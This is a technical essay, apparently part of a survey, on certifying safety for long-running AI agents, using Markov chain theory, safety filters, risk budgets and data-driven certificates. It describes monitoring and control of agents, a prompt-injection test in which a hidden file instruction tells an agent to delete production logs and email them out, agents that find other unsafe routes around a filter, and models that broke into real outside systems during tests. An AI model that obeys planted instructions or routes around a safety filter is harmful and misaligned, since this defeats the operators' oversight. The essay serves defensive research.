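The argument mostly fails for a learned component. A neural network's code doesn't forbid any particular output, and a softmax gives every output a positive probability, so "the agent never does this" means only that it hasn't done so in past tests. The description of an action can also hide possible transitions. In the running example, "work" leads only to W or D. But if a language model works by writing commands that a computer executes, "work" can lead to any state that some command could produce, including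 V. An analyst who can't rule this out has to draw an arrow from W to V.

To show that an agent is safe, the cautious choice is to draw every arrow that nobody can rule out. If no route leads to V in this larger graph, none does in the real one. This doesn't work for proving that failure is certain, because a doubtful arrow can lead to safety as well as to V. Suppose the leaky version has a doubtful arrow from D to P, and P has no way out. The analyst has to keep this arrow, because the violation isn't almost sure if the arrow exists. If the doubtful arrow instead goes from D to V, the analyst has to leave it out, because without it the agent never violates its requirement.

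## When does the graph stop deciding?

The theorem that the graph alone determines the answers to the qualitative questions assumes finitely many states and risks that don't shrink towards zero. If either assumption fails, two systems with the same graph can have different answers. Continuous states and hidden information cause related problems, though part of the result still holds in both cases.

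### A walk with no upper limit

Suppose a trading agent gains one dollar with probability p at each step and otherwise loses one. The state is its account balance, which has no upper limit, and the bad state is 0. A run of losses leads to 0 from any balance, so if there were only finitely many states, the agent would almost surely go broke for every p below 1.

Let h be the probability that an agent with one dollar ever reaches 0. It loses the dollar at once with probability 1 − p. Otherwise it has two dollars and must fall by one dollar twice, each time with probability h. So h = (1 − p) + ph², which has the solutions 1 and (1 − p)/p. h is the smaller solution, because the probability of reaching 0 within k steps starts at 0 and rises with k but can't pass that solution. Putting any lower value into the right-hand side gives a result no higher than the smaller solution.

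| Chance of a gain | Probability of reaching 0 from $1 | From $10 | Expected steps to reach 0 from $1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 1 | Infinite |
| 0.6 | 0.667 | 0.017 | Infinite |

All three rows have the same graph. In the middle row, the violation is certain but its expected waiting time is infinite, which can't happen in a finite chain.

The block argument fails because the shortest route from n dollars to 0 takes n steps and has probability (1 − p)^n, which has no positive lower bound as n grows. McIver and Morgan (2016), in *A new rule for almost-certain termination of probabilistic- and demonic programs*, give a rule that proves the case p = 0.5. It requires assigning each state a number that is 0 at the target and positive elsewhere. The number's expected value must never rise, and the number must have some chance of falling at each step. The rule also limits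 how fast the chance and size of a fall may shrink as the number grows.

In the trading example, the balance is such a number. Suppose the agent starts with s dollars, and choose a ceiling H. By the block argument, the agent almost surely either reaches 0 or passes H. The expected balance never rises above s, so the chance of passing H before reaching 0 is at most s/H. Since H can be as large as we like, the agent almost surely reaches 0. At p = 0.6, the expected balance rises by 0.2 dollars per step, so the balance no longer satisfies the rule.

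### Infinite chains in which the graph is enough

*Decisive Markov Chains* (Abdulla, Ben Henda and Mayr, 2007) describes the infinite chains that behave like finite ones. A chain is decisive for a set of bad states if, from every state, it almost surely reaches either a bad state or a state from which no bad state is reachable. All finite chains are decisive. In any decisive chain, a violation is almost sure exactly when a bad state is reachable from every state the system can reach before a violation, which is the test we used for finite chains. The trading agent's chain isn't decisive at p = 0.6, because a third of the runs from one dollar never reach 0, even though 0 is always reachable.

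One condition that guarantees decisiveness is a finite attractor, a finite set of states that the system almost surely reaches from anywhere and so keeps returning to forever. Because the set is finite, those of its states that can reach a bad state have a smallest positive probability of doing so, and the block argument works again. Abdulla and colleagues give the example of a system whose parts communicate through queues of unlimited length, where each message has a fixed probability of being lost at every step. Longer queues lose more messages on average, so the queues almost surely keep shrinking back to a limited size. An agent with an unlimited inbox in which old messages expire at random could behave the same way.

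A chain is also decisive if, from every state, the chance of ever reaching a bad state is either 0 or at least some fixed α > 0. This holds if every possible transition has probability at least β and every state that can reach a bad state can do so in at most N steps, because the chance of reaching one is then at least β^N. The trading agent's transitions meet the first condition, but there is no limit on how many steps it may need to reach a bad state. The agent whose engineers patch it after every visit to D needs at most two steps, but its risks have no positive lower limit.

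The same walk can be decisive for one bad state and not for another. Suppose the trading agent breaks a rule when its balance reaches 100, and somebody gives it a dollar whenever it has none. From any lower balance, the agent reaches 100 within 100 steps with probability at least p^100, so the violation is almost sure for every p above 0. At p = 0.4, however, it takes about 5 × 10^18 steps on average from an empty account.

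Even when the probabilities don't matter, a program may be unable to find the answer, because it can't search an infinite graph state by state. Abdulla and colleagues study systems with finitely many modes and several counters that rise or fall by at most one per step. If the bad states are those with certain modes, an algorithm can decide whether the system almost surely reaches one. If a state is bad whenever its counters are large enough, the answer still depends only on the graph, but no algorithm can decide it in every case.

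In a decisive chain, a program can approximate the probability of a violation by listing longer and longer paths, if it can tell which states can still reach a bad state. It separately adds up the probability of the paths that have reached a bad state and of those that can no longer reach one. The remaining probability tends to zero, so the two sums give lower and upper bounds on the answer that get as close together as we like. The method fails for the trading agent at p = 0.6, starting with one dollar, because the remaining probability never falls below a third.

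### Risks that change over time

An agent's risk may change as engineers repair it or as its surroundings change. Let r_t be the chance of a violation at step t for an agent that has been safe until then. The probability of surviving the first T steps is (1 − r_1)(1 − r_2)…(1 − r_T). The table compares four cases that share the same graph, where a violation is possible at every step.

| Risk at step t | Sum of all risks | Chance of surviving 1,000 steps | Chance of surviving forever |
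|---|---|---|---|
| 1/(t + 1)² | 0.645 | 0.5005 | 0.5 |
| 1/2^t | 1 | 0.289 | 0.289 |
| 0.001 | Infinite | 0.368 | 0 |
| 1/(t + 1) | Infinite | 0.001 | 0 |

If no single risk equals 1, the chance of surviving forever is positive exactly when the sum of the risks is finite. Since 1 − r is at most e^(−r), the chance of surviving T steps is at most e^(−S), where S is the sum of the first T risks. This bound tends to zero if S grows without limit. If the sum is finite, the risks after some step add up to less than 1/2, so a process that survives to that step has a chance below 1/2 of a later violation. The chance of surviving to that step is positive because it is a product of finitely many positive numbers.

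A real agent's risk also depends on what has already happened to it. Suppose that after every safe history the chance of a violation at the next step is at least ε > 0. As in the block argument, the agent then survives n steps with probability at most (1 − ε)^n. This doesn't require independent steps, a finite number of states or a next state that depends only on the present one. A violation is still certain eventually if the lower bound shrinks over time, provided that the bounds sum to infinity.

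The limit has to hold after every safe history, not just on average. Suppose half of all copies of an agent have a flaw that causes a violation with probability 0.01 at each step, and the other half have none. The average risk at the first step is 0.005, but half the copies never cause a violation. The average risk among copies that haven't yet caused one falls over time as the flawed copies drop out, although no copy becomes safer.

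*Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) describes this problem for data on how often AI agents fail at tasks of different lengths. Ord found in 2025 that a constant failure rate per minute of human working time fitted the data well. Later analyses found that the rate declines. In these analyses, the chance of success on a task that takes a human t minutes is exp(−(t/s)^κ), where s is a constant and κ is between 0.6 and 0.9 for the best models. But a mixture of tasks with different constant rates also produces a declining overall rate, so we can't tell from these data whether the risk falls during a task.

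Even if a decline of this kind is real, an agent that runs indefinitely will almost surely fail, because the accumulated risk, (t/s)^κ, grows without limit for every κ above 0. The data concern failed tasks rather than safety violations, but a violation rate that declined in the same way would also make a violation almost sure.

### Long-running language agents

In 2026, two groups applied the argument about risks to language-model agents. Shen, Zhang and colleagues, in *A GHOST in Long-Horizon Agents*, studied agents that overlook a safety rule after a long conversation. In one scenario, the user asks the agent to delete a file but to back it up first. After 84 messages about other subjects, the user asks the agent to resume the deletion. Across 103 scenarios, GPT-5.5 finished the task unsafely in 12.4% of runs when the user didn't repeat the rule and in 1.0% when the user did.

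Shen and colleagues prove that a violation is almost sure if the lower bounds on the risk have an infinite sum. They count opportunities to break the rule rather than messages. They note that the theorem doesn't imply that every agent with some randomness must eventually break a rule, and give risks of 1/2^k at the k-th opportunity as a counterexample. They add that an agent may reach a region in which no violation is possible, and that resetting the conversation or repeating the rule may make the lower bounds shrink fast enough for their sum to be finite.

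The experiments don't establish that the theorem's condition holds for a real agent. If the risk were at least 12.4% after every safe history, at most about 7% of agents would survive 20 opportunities to break the rule. But each run contained only one resumed task, so the experiments measured an average over scenarios. An agent that has got through 19 opportunities may be in a setting where it reliably remembers the rule, so its risk at the next one could be below 12.4%.

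*Safety Does Not Compose* (Wu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) studies agents that work through a series of tasks while an attacker tries to mislead them. If its failures are independent, a defence that stops 95% of attacks on each task fails at least once in 14 tasks with probability 0.51. The paper adds that independence isn't needed if the risk on each task stays above a fixed level whatever has happened before, and if the agent attempts every task without a stopping rule.

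In their own tests, with a standard defence that treats each task separately, attacks had succeeded in 2.9% of runs after five tasks, 6.2% after ten and still 6.2% after 20. A constant risk that gave 2.9% after five tasks would have given 11.1% after 20. Wu, Jia and colleagues caution that the plateau doesn't imply a fixed positive risk on every retry. One possible reason for it is that a filter with fixed rules treats the same input the same way every time, so repeating a blocked attack gives the attacker no new chance.

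To prove safety, an analyst needs upper limits on the risk at each step instead. *AI Harness* (2026) points out that these don't require independence either, but that a constant positive limit gives no guarantee for an endless run. If the limits for all the steps added up to 0.01, the agent would survive forever with probability at least 0.99. The analyst would then have to justify limits that keep shrinking and that cover failures nobody has thought to include in the model.

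### Continuous states

A robot's state may consist of its position and speed, which can take any value in a range. A graph with separate arrows can no longer describe such a system, but we can still ask which next states are possible. Wu, Ong and Xue (2026), in *PAC Infinite-Time Safety Guarantees for Stochastic Systems with Unknown Probabilistic Distributions*, study systems in which a fixed rule f computes the next state from the current state and a random disturbance, such as a gust of wind. Their theorem has four assumptions.

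- The rule f is known and continuous, so small changes in the state or the disturbance change the next state only slightly.
- The disturbances are independent and have the same distribution at every step.
- The possible disturbances form a known, closed and bounded set, and the system has a positive chance of receiving a disturbance arbitrarily close to any of them.
- The safe states form a closed and bounded set.

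A robust invariant set is a set of safe states that no possible disturbance can push the system out of. It is the continuous counterpart of a closed safe set. The theorem states that if the safe set contains a non-empty, closed and bounded robust invariant set, then some starting state gives the system a positive chance of staying safe forever. Otherwise, the chance is zero from every start. Whether such a set exists depends on which disturbances are possible, not on how probable they are.

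One direction is immediate, since a system that starts in a robust invariant set stays there. For the other, consider for each k the set of states from which no sequence of k disturbances leads out of the safe set. These sets are closed and bounded, and each contains the next. If none of them is empty, the states common to all of them form a nonempty robust invariant set. If one of them is empty, then from every safe state some sequence of k disturbances leads to a violation, and so do all sufficiently similar sequences from all sufficiently close states. Because the safe set is closed and bounded, the chance of a violation within k steps has a positive lower bound that holds for every safe state, and the block argument shows that a violation is almost sure.

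The trading agent shows why the safe set has to be bounded. Its safe balances are 1, 2, 3 and so on. No set of them is robustly invariant, because a run of losses can take any balance to 0, yet at p = 0.6 the agent has a positive chance of surviving forever.

The theorem is weaker than its finite counterpart because it doesn't identify which starting states have a chance of staying safe forever. Suppose an agent has a fault x and a safety margin. At each step, x becomes x/(1 + x), so a fault of 1/2 shrinks to 1/3, then 1/4, and so on. The margin becomes d − x, where d is a random number between 0 and 1, and a negative margin is a violation. The safe states are those with a fault between 0 and 1/2 and a margin between 0 and 1. The safe states with x = 0 form a robust invariant set, but an agent that starts with x = 1/2 never reaches it.

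If all values of d are equally likely, the risks from that start are 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, and the agent almost surely violates the requirement. If larger values are more likely, so that d is below x with probability x², the risks are 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on, and the agent survives forever with probability 1/2. The possible disturbances are the same in both cases, and all four assumptions hold.

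Wu, Ong and Xue use the theorem to find starting states with a guaranteed minimum chance of survival. They compute a robust invariant set, then use sampled disturbances to find a lower limit on the chance of reaching it without leaving the safe set. In one example, the safe set is a disc of radius 1, and each step multiplies the distance r from the centre by |0.5 + (0.4 + r²)d|, where the disturbance d is between −1 and 1. In the worst case, d = 1, the distance grows whenever r² is above 0.1, so the largest robust invariant set covers only 10% of the disc. But d is usually close to 0, and the distance then roughly halves.

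With 99.9% confidence, the method certified a positive chance of lasting safety from starting points in 86.9% of the disc. From a point at distance 0.45, the certified chance was 0.94. Finitely many samples are enough here because the analyst already knows f and the set of possible disturbances, which together take the place of the graph.

### When the agent can't see its state

In a partially observable MDP, the agent sees only observations, which may not reveal the state. Suppose the agent in the running example can't tell W from D. It can "carry on", which means working in W and retrying in D, or "stop", which takes it to P from either state. It starts in W. After carrying on for one step, it may be in W or D, and carrying on again might lead to V. To be certain of avoiding a violation, it has to stop and then resume from P, so it works on only one step in three. An agent that could see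 its state would work about 96% of the time.

After each observation, the agent can compute the set of states it might be in, which depends only on which transitions and observations are possible. An analyst can apply the deletion procedure for closed safe sets to these sets instead of to single states, and so decide whether some policy is certain to avoid violation. A model with N states has up to 2^N such sets, so this can take far longer than when the agent sees everything.

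The graph also determines whether every policy violates almost surely. Every policy does so exactly when no path of good states leads to a state from which an agent that knew it was there could avoid violation for certain. If such a path exists, a policy can take the actions along it and then act as if it had reached that state, with a positive chance of being right. If none exists, then from every state that the system can reach before a violation, any policy has a probability of at least p_min^(2^N) of violating within 2^N steps, where p_min also covers the observation probabilities. By the block argument, violation is again almost sure. Shen and colleagues credit a 2010 paper by Chatterjee, Doyen and Henzinger with a similar result.

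The probabilities matter when we ask how close to 1 a policy can bring the chance of reaching a bad state. Suppose an attacker faces one of two versions of an agent, each with probability 1/2, and can't see which. Each version has its own weakness, and trying the wrong one gets the attacker blocked for good. Before attacking, the attacker can ask any number of harmless questions. One version answers "yes" 60% of the time and the other 40%.

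After 101 questions, an attacker who goes by the majority of the answers picks the right weakness about 98% of the time. More questions bring this as close to 100% as the attacker likes, but never to 100%, because any finite number of answers can mislead. If both versions answered "yes" half the time, the graph would be the same, but the answers would carry no information and the attacker could never do better than 50%. When the attacker sees the whole state, some policy attains the largest probability, so an attacker who can get arbitrarily close to 100% can also reach it.

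| Question under partial observation | What determines the answer |
|---|---|
| Is every policy safe? | The graph |
| Can some policy avoid violation for certain? | The graph |
| Does every policy violate almost surely? | The graph |
| Can some policy violate almost surely? | The graph |
| Can policies bring the probability of violation arbitrarily close to 1? | The probabilities |
| Can some policy make the probability of violation exceed 0.5? | The probabilities |

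No algorithm can answer either of the last two questions for every finite model, even when the policy observes nothing. An analyst can still try particular policies, as in the example, to compute lower bounds on what an attacker could achieve.

### Every real computer is finite

Infinite models are still relevant to real computers, even though every real computer has a finite memory. If a computer's transition probabilities are constant, the theorem about finite chains applies to it exactly, but the theorem gives almost no practical information because there are so many states. A memory of 8,192 bits, which is tiny by current standards, has about 10^2466 possible states. A language model that reads up to 100,000 pieces of text, each from a vocabulary of 100,000, can receive about 10^500,000 different inputs. The proof's lower limit, p_min^n, was already too small to be useful for 100 good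 states, and it is far smaller for these systems.

Suppose the trading agent's account can hold at most 100 dollars and any further gains are lost. This makes the chain finite, so the agent almost surely goes broke even at p = 0.6. But the expected time to go broke from one dollar is 5 × (1.5^100 − 1) steps, or about 2 × 10^18, which is four trillion years at one step per minute. About two thirds of the runs fail early. The others climb towards the limit and stay away from 0 for longer than anyone could observe. The finite model's answer of 1 is correct, but for any realistic period the infinite model's answer of 0.667 describes the agent much better.

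Checking one finite size at a time also doesn't settle what happens at all sizes. *Regular Model Checking for Systems with Effectively Regular Reachability Relation* (Esparza and Krasotin, 2025) describes a row of cells, some holding tokens. At each step a token moves to a neighbouring cell and absorbs any token there. For every fixed length, the row almost surely ends up with a single token, whatever the positive probabilities are. If the row can also grow and shrink, this no longer holds for all probabilities. Esparza and Krasotin also prove that no algorithm can decide in general whether such a system almost surely reaches a target at every fixed length, even when the algorithm is given a finite description of which configurations can reach which.

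With finite memory, whether a violation is almost sure can depend on details unrelated to safety. Suppose a program computes the patched agent's risk on the nth visit to D as 1/(n + 1)² and stores n in a 64-bit counter. If the counter stops at its largest value, the risk levels off at about 3 × 10^−39 per visit, and a violation is almost sure. If the program instead rounds every risk below 10^−30 to zero, the agent survives forever with probability of about 1/2. Over the first billion visits, the chance of a violation is about 1/2 in either case.

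## What can be certified for an agent meant to run indefinitely?

A certifier, such as a regulator or an independent auditor, can make four kinds of claim about whether an agent will violate its requirement. The table gives the evidence each claim needs, with an example from the agent that works in W, slips into D and may retry or park there.

| Claim | Evidence | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Violation is impossible | A complete list of possible transitions, and a closed safe set that the agent never leaves | The agent always parks in D |
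| The probability is at most x over all time | Upper limits on the risk at each step that hold after every safe history and add up to at most x | The agent retries on its first two visits to D and then always parks, so x is 0.0975 |
| The probability is at most x within T steps | Upper limits on the transition probabilities, and a known starting state | The agent always retries, and its risk within 100 steps is 9% |
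| Violation is certain in the end | A complete list of states, a route to a bad state from every state the agent can reach, and risks that don't shrink to zero | The agent always retries |

More than one claim can be true of the same agent, as the last two rows show. A certificate of certain failure is useful mainly to designers, because it shows that the design needs to change.

In a finite model with constant probabilities, a run that never reaches a bad state almost surely ends in a set of safe states that it cannot leave. A bound on risk over all time therefore depends on the claim that leaving such a set is impossible. To certify a total risk of at most 1%, the certifier has to show that the agent has at least a 99% chance of reaching such a set.

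### Filters that make violation impossible

A safety filter is a program that checks each action an agent proposes and blocks or replaces some of them. To make violation impossible, the filter uses a closed safe set. It allows an action if all its possible outcomes lie in the set, and otherwise replaces it with one whose possible outcomes all do. In the running example the set is {W, D, P}, and the filter intervenes only when the agent proposes "retry", which it replaces with "park". This works even for a language model that never rules out any action.

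*Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) studies filters that use the largest closed safe set and proves that no policy starting outside this set is safe for all time with probability 1. As in the earlier argument for finite models, the states from which a policy is safe with probability 1 form a closed safe set, so the largest such set contains them. The proof covers only policies that depend on the current state, but it allows continuous states.

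Any more lenient filter would therefore lose the guarantee, because a policy has a positive probability of a violation if it sometimes takes an action that might lead out of the largest set.

Computing the set exactly is often impractical, so Oh and colleagues tested approximate filters on a simulated car. One filter simulated up to 100 steps ahead to check that a fallback policy could still stop the car. With this filter, there were no violations while the car learned two tasks, in five runs of each. Another filter used a neural network to estimate whether the car's state was safe, and some violations occurred.

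A filter also has to recognise a violation before it happens. In *What Can Be Enforced?*, Ray (2026) analyses programs that check an LLM agent's tool calls and gives the example of an assistant that sends emails and payments. A program can enforce a daily limit on payments exactly, by keeping a running total. It can't enforce "every payment is eventually followed by a confirmation", because it can't take back a payment, and blocking payments would also stop an agent that was going to confirm them.

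Enforcing a rule against emailing personal data to strangers requires judging what counts as personal data, and a classifier that does this will sometimes be wrong. Suppose it misses each forbidden email with probability 1%, regardless of what happened before, and the agent proposes one forbidden email every day. Over unlimited time, a forbidden email is almost surely sent, and the first is sent after 100 days on average. Ray shows how to set the classifier's threshold so that the average miss rate stays below a chosen limit, but the only threshold that achieves this may block every email.

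### Limiting the risk of each decision

Some filters allow a little risk. For each proposed action, the filter calculates the probability that the agent would avoid a violation if it took the action and then behaved as safely as possible. The action passes if this probability is at least some fraction, say 90%, of the highest probability among the available actions.

In the running example, this filter lets the agent retry every time, because it makes the same calculation on each visit to D. An agent that retries once and parks from then on avoids a violation with probability 0.95, which is above the threshold. But an agent that always retries violates its requirement almost surely, even though each of its decisions passed the filter.

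*Towards Responsible AI* (Cano Córdoba, 2025) gives a similar example. From the starting state, one action leads back to the start with probability ε and otherwise to a violation. The other action ends the run, almost always safely. The filter allows the risky action whenever ε is at least the threshold. If ε and the threshold are both 0.99 and the other action is perfectly safe, an agent that takes the risky action 99.99% of the time survives with a probability of only about 1%. Taking the risky action even more often brings the survival probability as close to zero as we like. A stricter threshold doesn't help, because the same problem arises when ε is closer to 1.

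*RECREG* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2026) avoids this by giving each step a smaller risk allowance than the last. It trains a backup policy to avoid violations. The agent's action passes only if the risk of taking it, and then following the backup policy forever, is below that step's allowance. Otherwise the backup policy acts. Allowances of 6x/(π²(t + 1)²) at steps t = 0, 1, 2, ... add up to x, so they can limit the risk over all time.

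This works because the risk of a violation if the backup policy took over now stays the same on average while that policy acts, and each agent action that passes raises it by less than that step's allowance. The total risk is therefore at most the backup policy's risk at the start plus the sum of the allowances.

Under Goodall and Belardinelli's theorem, the total risk is at most x if the starting risk and the sum of the allowances are each at most x, but the total can in fact exceed x. Suppose x is 10%, the task has ten steps, and each step has an allowance of 1%. The first step carries a 9% risk that no policy can avoid, and at each of the other nine the agent takes an action with a 0.99% risk. Every decision obeys the filter, but the total risk is 16.8%. Designers can correct this by limiting the starting risk and the sum of the allowances to x/2 each. If the backup policy starts with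 no risk, as "always park" does, the theorem holds as stated.

Fixed allowances waste much of the permitted risk, since the agent may have no use for it at the steps that get the most. Goodall and Belardinelli also describe a running budget, from which the filter subtracts only the immediate risk of each action. In the running example with a budget of 0.1, a first retry uses 0.05. If the agent survives, the remaining 0.05 is divided by the 0.95 chance of survival, which gives about 0.053, enough for one more retry. After that the agent always has to park. They tested the method on four small models with known probabilities and targets between 95% and 99% safety. It met the target on three models and reached 95.1% on the fourth, where the target was 96%, a shortfall within the margin of error.

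In a finite model, a filter whose risk allowance shrinks toward zero eventually becomes strict, meaning it permits only actions with no risk. This is because there are finitely many state-action pairs, so the nonzero risks have a smallest value, and the allowance falls below it at some point. If the filter has to estimate the risks from data, the number of observations it needs grows with the inverse square of the allowance, so it increases without limit as the allowance shrinks.

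### Certificates for a fixed number of steps

*Controller-Agnostic Runtime Safety Certificates for Tool-Using AI Agents via Data-Driven Robust Reachability* (Baheri and Wei, 2026) certifies a filter for LLM agents that act through tools. Engineers choose a few yes-or-no facts, such as whether the agent has permission to write files, and each combination of answers is a state. In each state the filter permits certain types of tool call. One type, "halt", hands control to a human and ends the task.

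The certificate puts an upper limit on the probability that the agent reaches an unsafe state within T calls. With a chosen confidence, such as 95%, the limit holds for every agent that makes only permitted calls, so an operator can replace the language model without recalculating the limit.

Baheri and Wei calculate the limit from logs. They count how often each outcome followed each call in each state, and put a margin of error around the estimated probabilities. They then run value iteration for T rounds, using the worst probabilities within the margin and the worst permitted call. They fix the number of log entries for each call in advance, because the logs come from an agent whose choices depended on earlier outcomes. The certificate depends on four assumptions.

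- The next state depends only on the current state and the call.
- Unsafe states are permanent.
- The agent can always halt, and halting is safe.
- The outcome of a call doesn't depend on which agent makes it.

The engineers must also be able to list every possible outcome of each call, though not its probability. If the first assumption is slightly wrong, the limit has to rise. For example, if the earlier history can change a call's outcome probabilities by at most 0.01 in total, the limit rises by 0.005 per call, or 0.05 over ten calls. After 200 calls the correction reaches 1, so the limit no longer excludes anything.

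In a test on a grid where the true probabilities were known, Baheri and Wei built 100 filters at each of two sample sizes, each from a separate set of logs. They allowed a risk of 10% within 16 steps. All 200 filters kept the true risk below both 10% and their own certified limit. The certified limits were cautious, averaging about 7.5%, whereas the true risks averaged 0.2% with the smaller samples and 0.8% with the larger ones.

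They then tested the filter in a simulated file system with a scripted agent and six configurations of small open language models. Each agent ran 150 tasks, with at most ten executed calls per task. In about a quarter of the tasks, a file contained a hidden instruction to delete the production logs and email them out. Without the filter, the share of tasks that ended unsafely ranged from 0% to 84.7% across agents. With the filter, none of the 1,050 tasks ended unsafely, so the average unsafe rate is below 0.29% with 95% confidence.

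The certified risk in the file system was 0.00. The logs alone can't justify a figure that low, because even with 4,000 entries per call, the margin of error allows a probability of up to about 3% for an outcome that never occurred. The engineers' lists of possible outcomes must therefore have ruled out harm from the permitted calls. A rival filter that treated the logged frequencies as exact also certified zero risk, but it permitted calls whose dangers had never appeared in the logs, and an adversarial agent caused harm every time.

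These lists matter even more over long periods. Suppose the agent makes one call a minute for a month, which is 43,200 calls, and the certifier wants a total risk of at most 0.1%. If the agent can repeat a call that might cause harm, the risk per call must be below about one in 43 million. Showing this would take about 8 quadrillion clean observations with Baheri and Wei's margin of error, and 130 million even with the 3/N rule for clean records. In practice, the filter has to block every repeatable call whose list of outcomes includes harm.

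*AI Harness*, by Zhong and Zhu, takes a worst-case approach to the same kind of agent. The language model proposes an action, and the program that runs it may accept, rewrite, delay or abort the proposal. The tool may then produce any outcome from a known set. Zhong and Zhu certify safety for unlimited time with a version of the deletion procedure for closed safe sets that keeps a state only if every proposal has a safe response. Because a program can stay safe by stalling, they use a separate certificate to show that the agent will finish its task within a known number of steps, even in the worst case.

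The certificates require a finite model whose states include, or cautiously allow for, any history that still matters. They also require the program to verify that the agent has reached its goal. Confirmation that a tool received a request isn't enough.

Zhong and Zhu's main result is that leaving out history can make a certificate fail even when the model still contains every proposal. Suppose an agent proposes to send a document. If the client has approved it, the program must send it today to meet a legal deadline, and if not, the program must block it. A safe response always exists if the state records whether the client approved. Otherwise, no single response is safe in both cases, and the certificate fails. In tests with a language model, they removed the program's access to status information, its ability to verify results or some of its powers to intervene, and each time the obstacle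 their theory predicts appeared.

*Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026) considers a chain of k steps, each of which the agent completes with probability p per attempt. If every failure sends the agent back to the start, the probability of completing the chain within B attempts is about Bp^k. If the agent keeps its progress, the probability is about (Bp)^k/k!. For three steps, p = 0.001 and 100 attempts, these probabilities are one in ten million and one in 6,000. If the chain leads to harm, the same record of isolated tests therefore supports very different claims depending on whether the deployed agent can resume where it failed.

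### What renewal costs

An operator can renew a certificate for a limited period each time it expires, but the risks accumulate. If the risk of a violation is 0.1% each month, the probability of at least one violation in 120 months is 1 − 0.999^120, or 11.3%. To keep the total over those ten years below 1%, each month's limit would have to be about 0.008%. With unlimited renewals, the monthly limits would have to shrink so that their sum stays below 1%. If the limit for month n were proportional to 1/n², the limit for month 120 would be about one in 2.4 million.

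These calculations assume that each month's limit holds for whatever state the agent is in when the month begins. Otherwise, the total risk can be underestimated. For example, the leaky agent can't violate its requirement in one step from W, so a certifier could truthfully put its one-step risk there at zero. An operator who renewed this certificate after every step without checking the state would calculate a total risk of zero for an agent that is certain to fail. Baheri and Wei's method gives a limit for every state, so an operator can check the limit for the agent's current state before renewing.

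Each certificate may also be wrong. If an operator calculates a new one from fresh logs every month with 95% confidence, about six out of 120 could be invalid. To be 95% confident that all 120 are valid, the operator needs 99.96% confidence in each. With Baheri and Wei's method, this takes only about 60% more observations for a filter with 96 combinations of state and call and two possible outcomes for each. If the surroundings haven't changed, an operator who reuses one set of logs doesn't need the higher confidence level, because the same margins of error support every renewal.

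*A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (2026) proposes certificates built from estimates of how often an agent meets its obligations. These estimates have to be redone from fresh runs whenever the language model is replaced. Baheri and Wei avoid this by assuming the worst about the agent's choices, which makes their filter more restrictive.

### A rate per flight hour

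Aviation regulators limit the probability of catastrophic failures rather than certify that an aircraft will never fail. Under AMC 25.1309, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency's guidance on the systems of large aeroplanes, each catastrophic failure must be extremely improbable, which means an average probability of about one in a billion or less per flight hour. No single failure may be enough to cause a catastrophe.

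The guidance derives the figure from accident history. Serious accidents had happened about once per million flight hours, and about a tenth of them were caused by the aircraft's systems. The regulators therefore set a target of one in ten million per hour for all system failures together and divided it among an assumed 100 kinds of catastrophic failure, which gives one in a billion per hour for each. At the full target rate, an aircraft has about a 1% chance of such an accident in 100,000 flight hours, and would almost surely have one if it flew forever.

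A failure rate makes it easy to calculate the total risk over any period, but somebody has to establish the rate. Engineers know how often many components fail, and they inspect and replace parts to stop the rate from rising. Without that knowledge, a system would have to run for about three billion hours, or 340,000 years, without a failure before anyone could be 95% confident that the rate is no higher than one in a billion per hour. The US Federal Aviation Administration's 1988 circular AC 25.1309-1A leaves software errors out of the calculation because nobody can tell how many remain after testing. The same difficulty applies to a language model.

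Higher error rates are easier to certify. *Conformal Selective Acting* (2026) bounds the share of errors among the answers a language model releases when it can also withhold answers. With high probability, the bound holds at all times simultaneously. It equals a chosen target plus an allowance for drift and a term that shrinks as the model releases more answers. If the target is 1% and the model releases 100 answers a day, the certificate permits about one error a day forever. That may be acceptable for wrong answers, but not for violations that must never happen.

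### Nobody runs an agent forever

If an operator knows when an agent will stop, the probability of a violation before then is the right figure to certify, and the probability over all time may not matter. But many operators don't set a stopping date, and they often run many copies. If each of 1,000 copies has an independent 0.1% risk per month, the chance of at least one violation within a month is 63%. A single copy would take about 83 years to reach that probability. A certificate that a violation is impossible covers any period and any number of copies, so renewing it only requires checking that the list of transitions is still correct.

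### The model may leave something out

Every certificate in this section depends on a list of possible outcomes. Baheri and Wei state that omitting one breaks their guarantee, whereas adding outcomes that can't occur only makes the limit more conservative. On their grid, treating every state as a possible outcome of every call roughly doubled the margin of error. Engineers can therefore include doubtful outcomes without breaking the guarantee, but if a doubtful outcome is harmful, the filter will probably have to block the call.

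The missing transition may be one that the designers thought they had ruled out. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) describes tests in which Claude models were told they were in a simulation but broke into real outside systems, because a misconfiguration had connected the tests to the internet.

A certifier can allow for such mistakes by stating a probability that the list is incomplete. If that probability is 1%, the claim "violation is impossible" becomes "the probability of a violation is at most 1%". The operator can also check each transition against the list as it occurs and stop the agent at the first one that isn't on it. This helps only if the unlisted transition doesn't itself lead to a violation.

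### A safe agent may have nothing useful to do

A filter that permits only "halt" passes every safety test, and Baheri and Wei call it "safe and useless". Oh and colleagues partly address this problem by proving that an agent that learns with a filter based on the largest closed safe set can do as well in the long run as the best policy that never violates the requirement. In their tests with the simulated car, agents that learned with the filters matched or outperformed agents that learned without them.

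The requirement may still greatly limit what the agent can do, and a cruder filter limits it more. Baheri and Wei's filter for the grid blocked 50.5% of the available moves, about twice as many as it would have blocked had it been able to use all the logged data. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* reports a study of customer-service tasks in which 94% of unsafe actions were blocked, but the agents found other unsafe routes, so in most settings they completed fewer than 5% of tasks both safely and correctly. The survey rates this evidence as very uncertain because it comes from a single study.

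What the agent does after a refusal also matters. In Baheri and Wei's tests, a model with three billion parameters tried to change file permissions before obtaining confirmation. When the filter refused and asked for another action, the model got the confirmation, and its success rate rose from 3.3% to 38.7%. A smaller model kept proposing the forbidden call until the filter halted it, and never completed a task. Ray points out that records of an agent running without a filter may not show how it will behave once a filter refuses its actions.

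A certifier should therefore require evidence that the agent can keep working as well as that it is safe. In the running example, the evidence must show that the agent can keep returning to W forever without using "retry". It can't do this if "resume" is unavailable, and only the designers can change that, for instance by letting an operator restart a parked agent.
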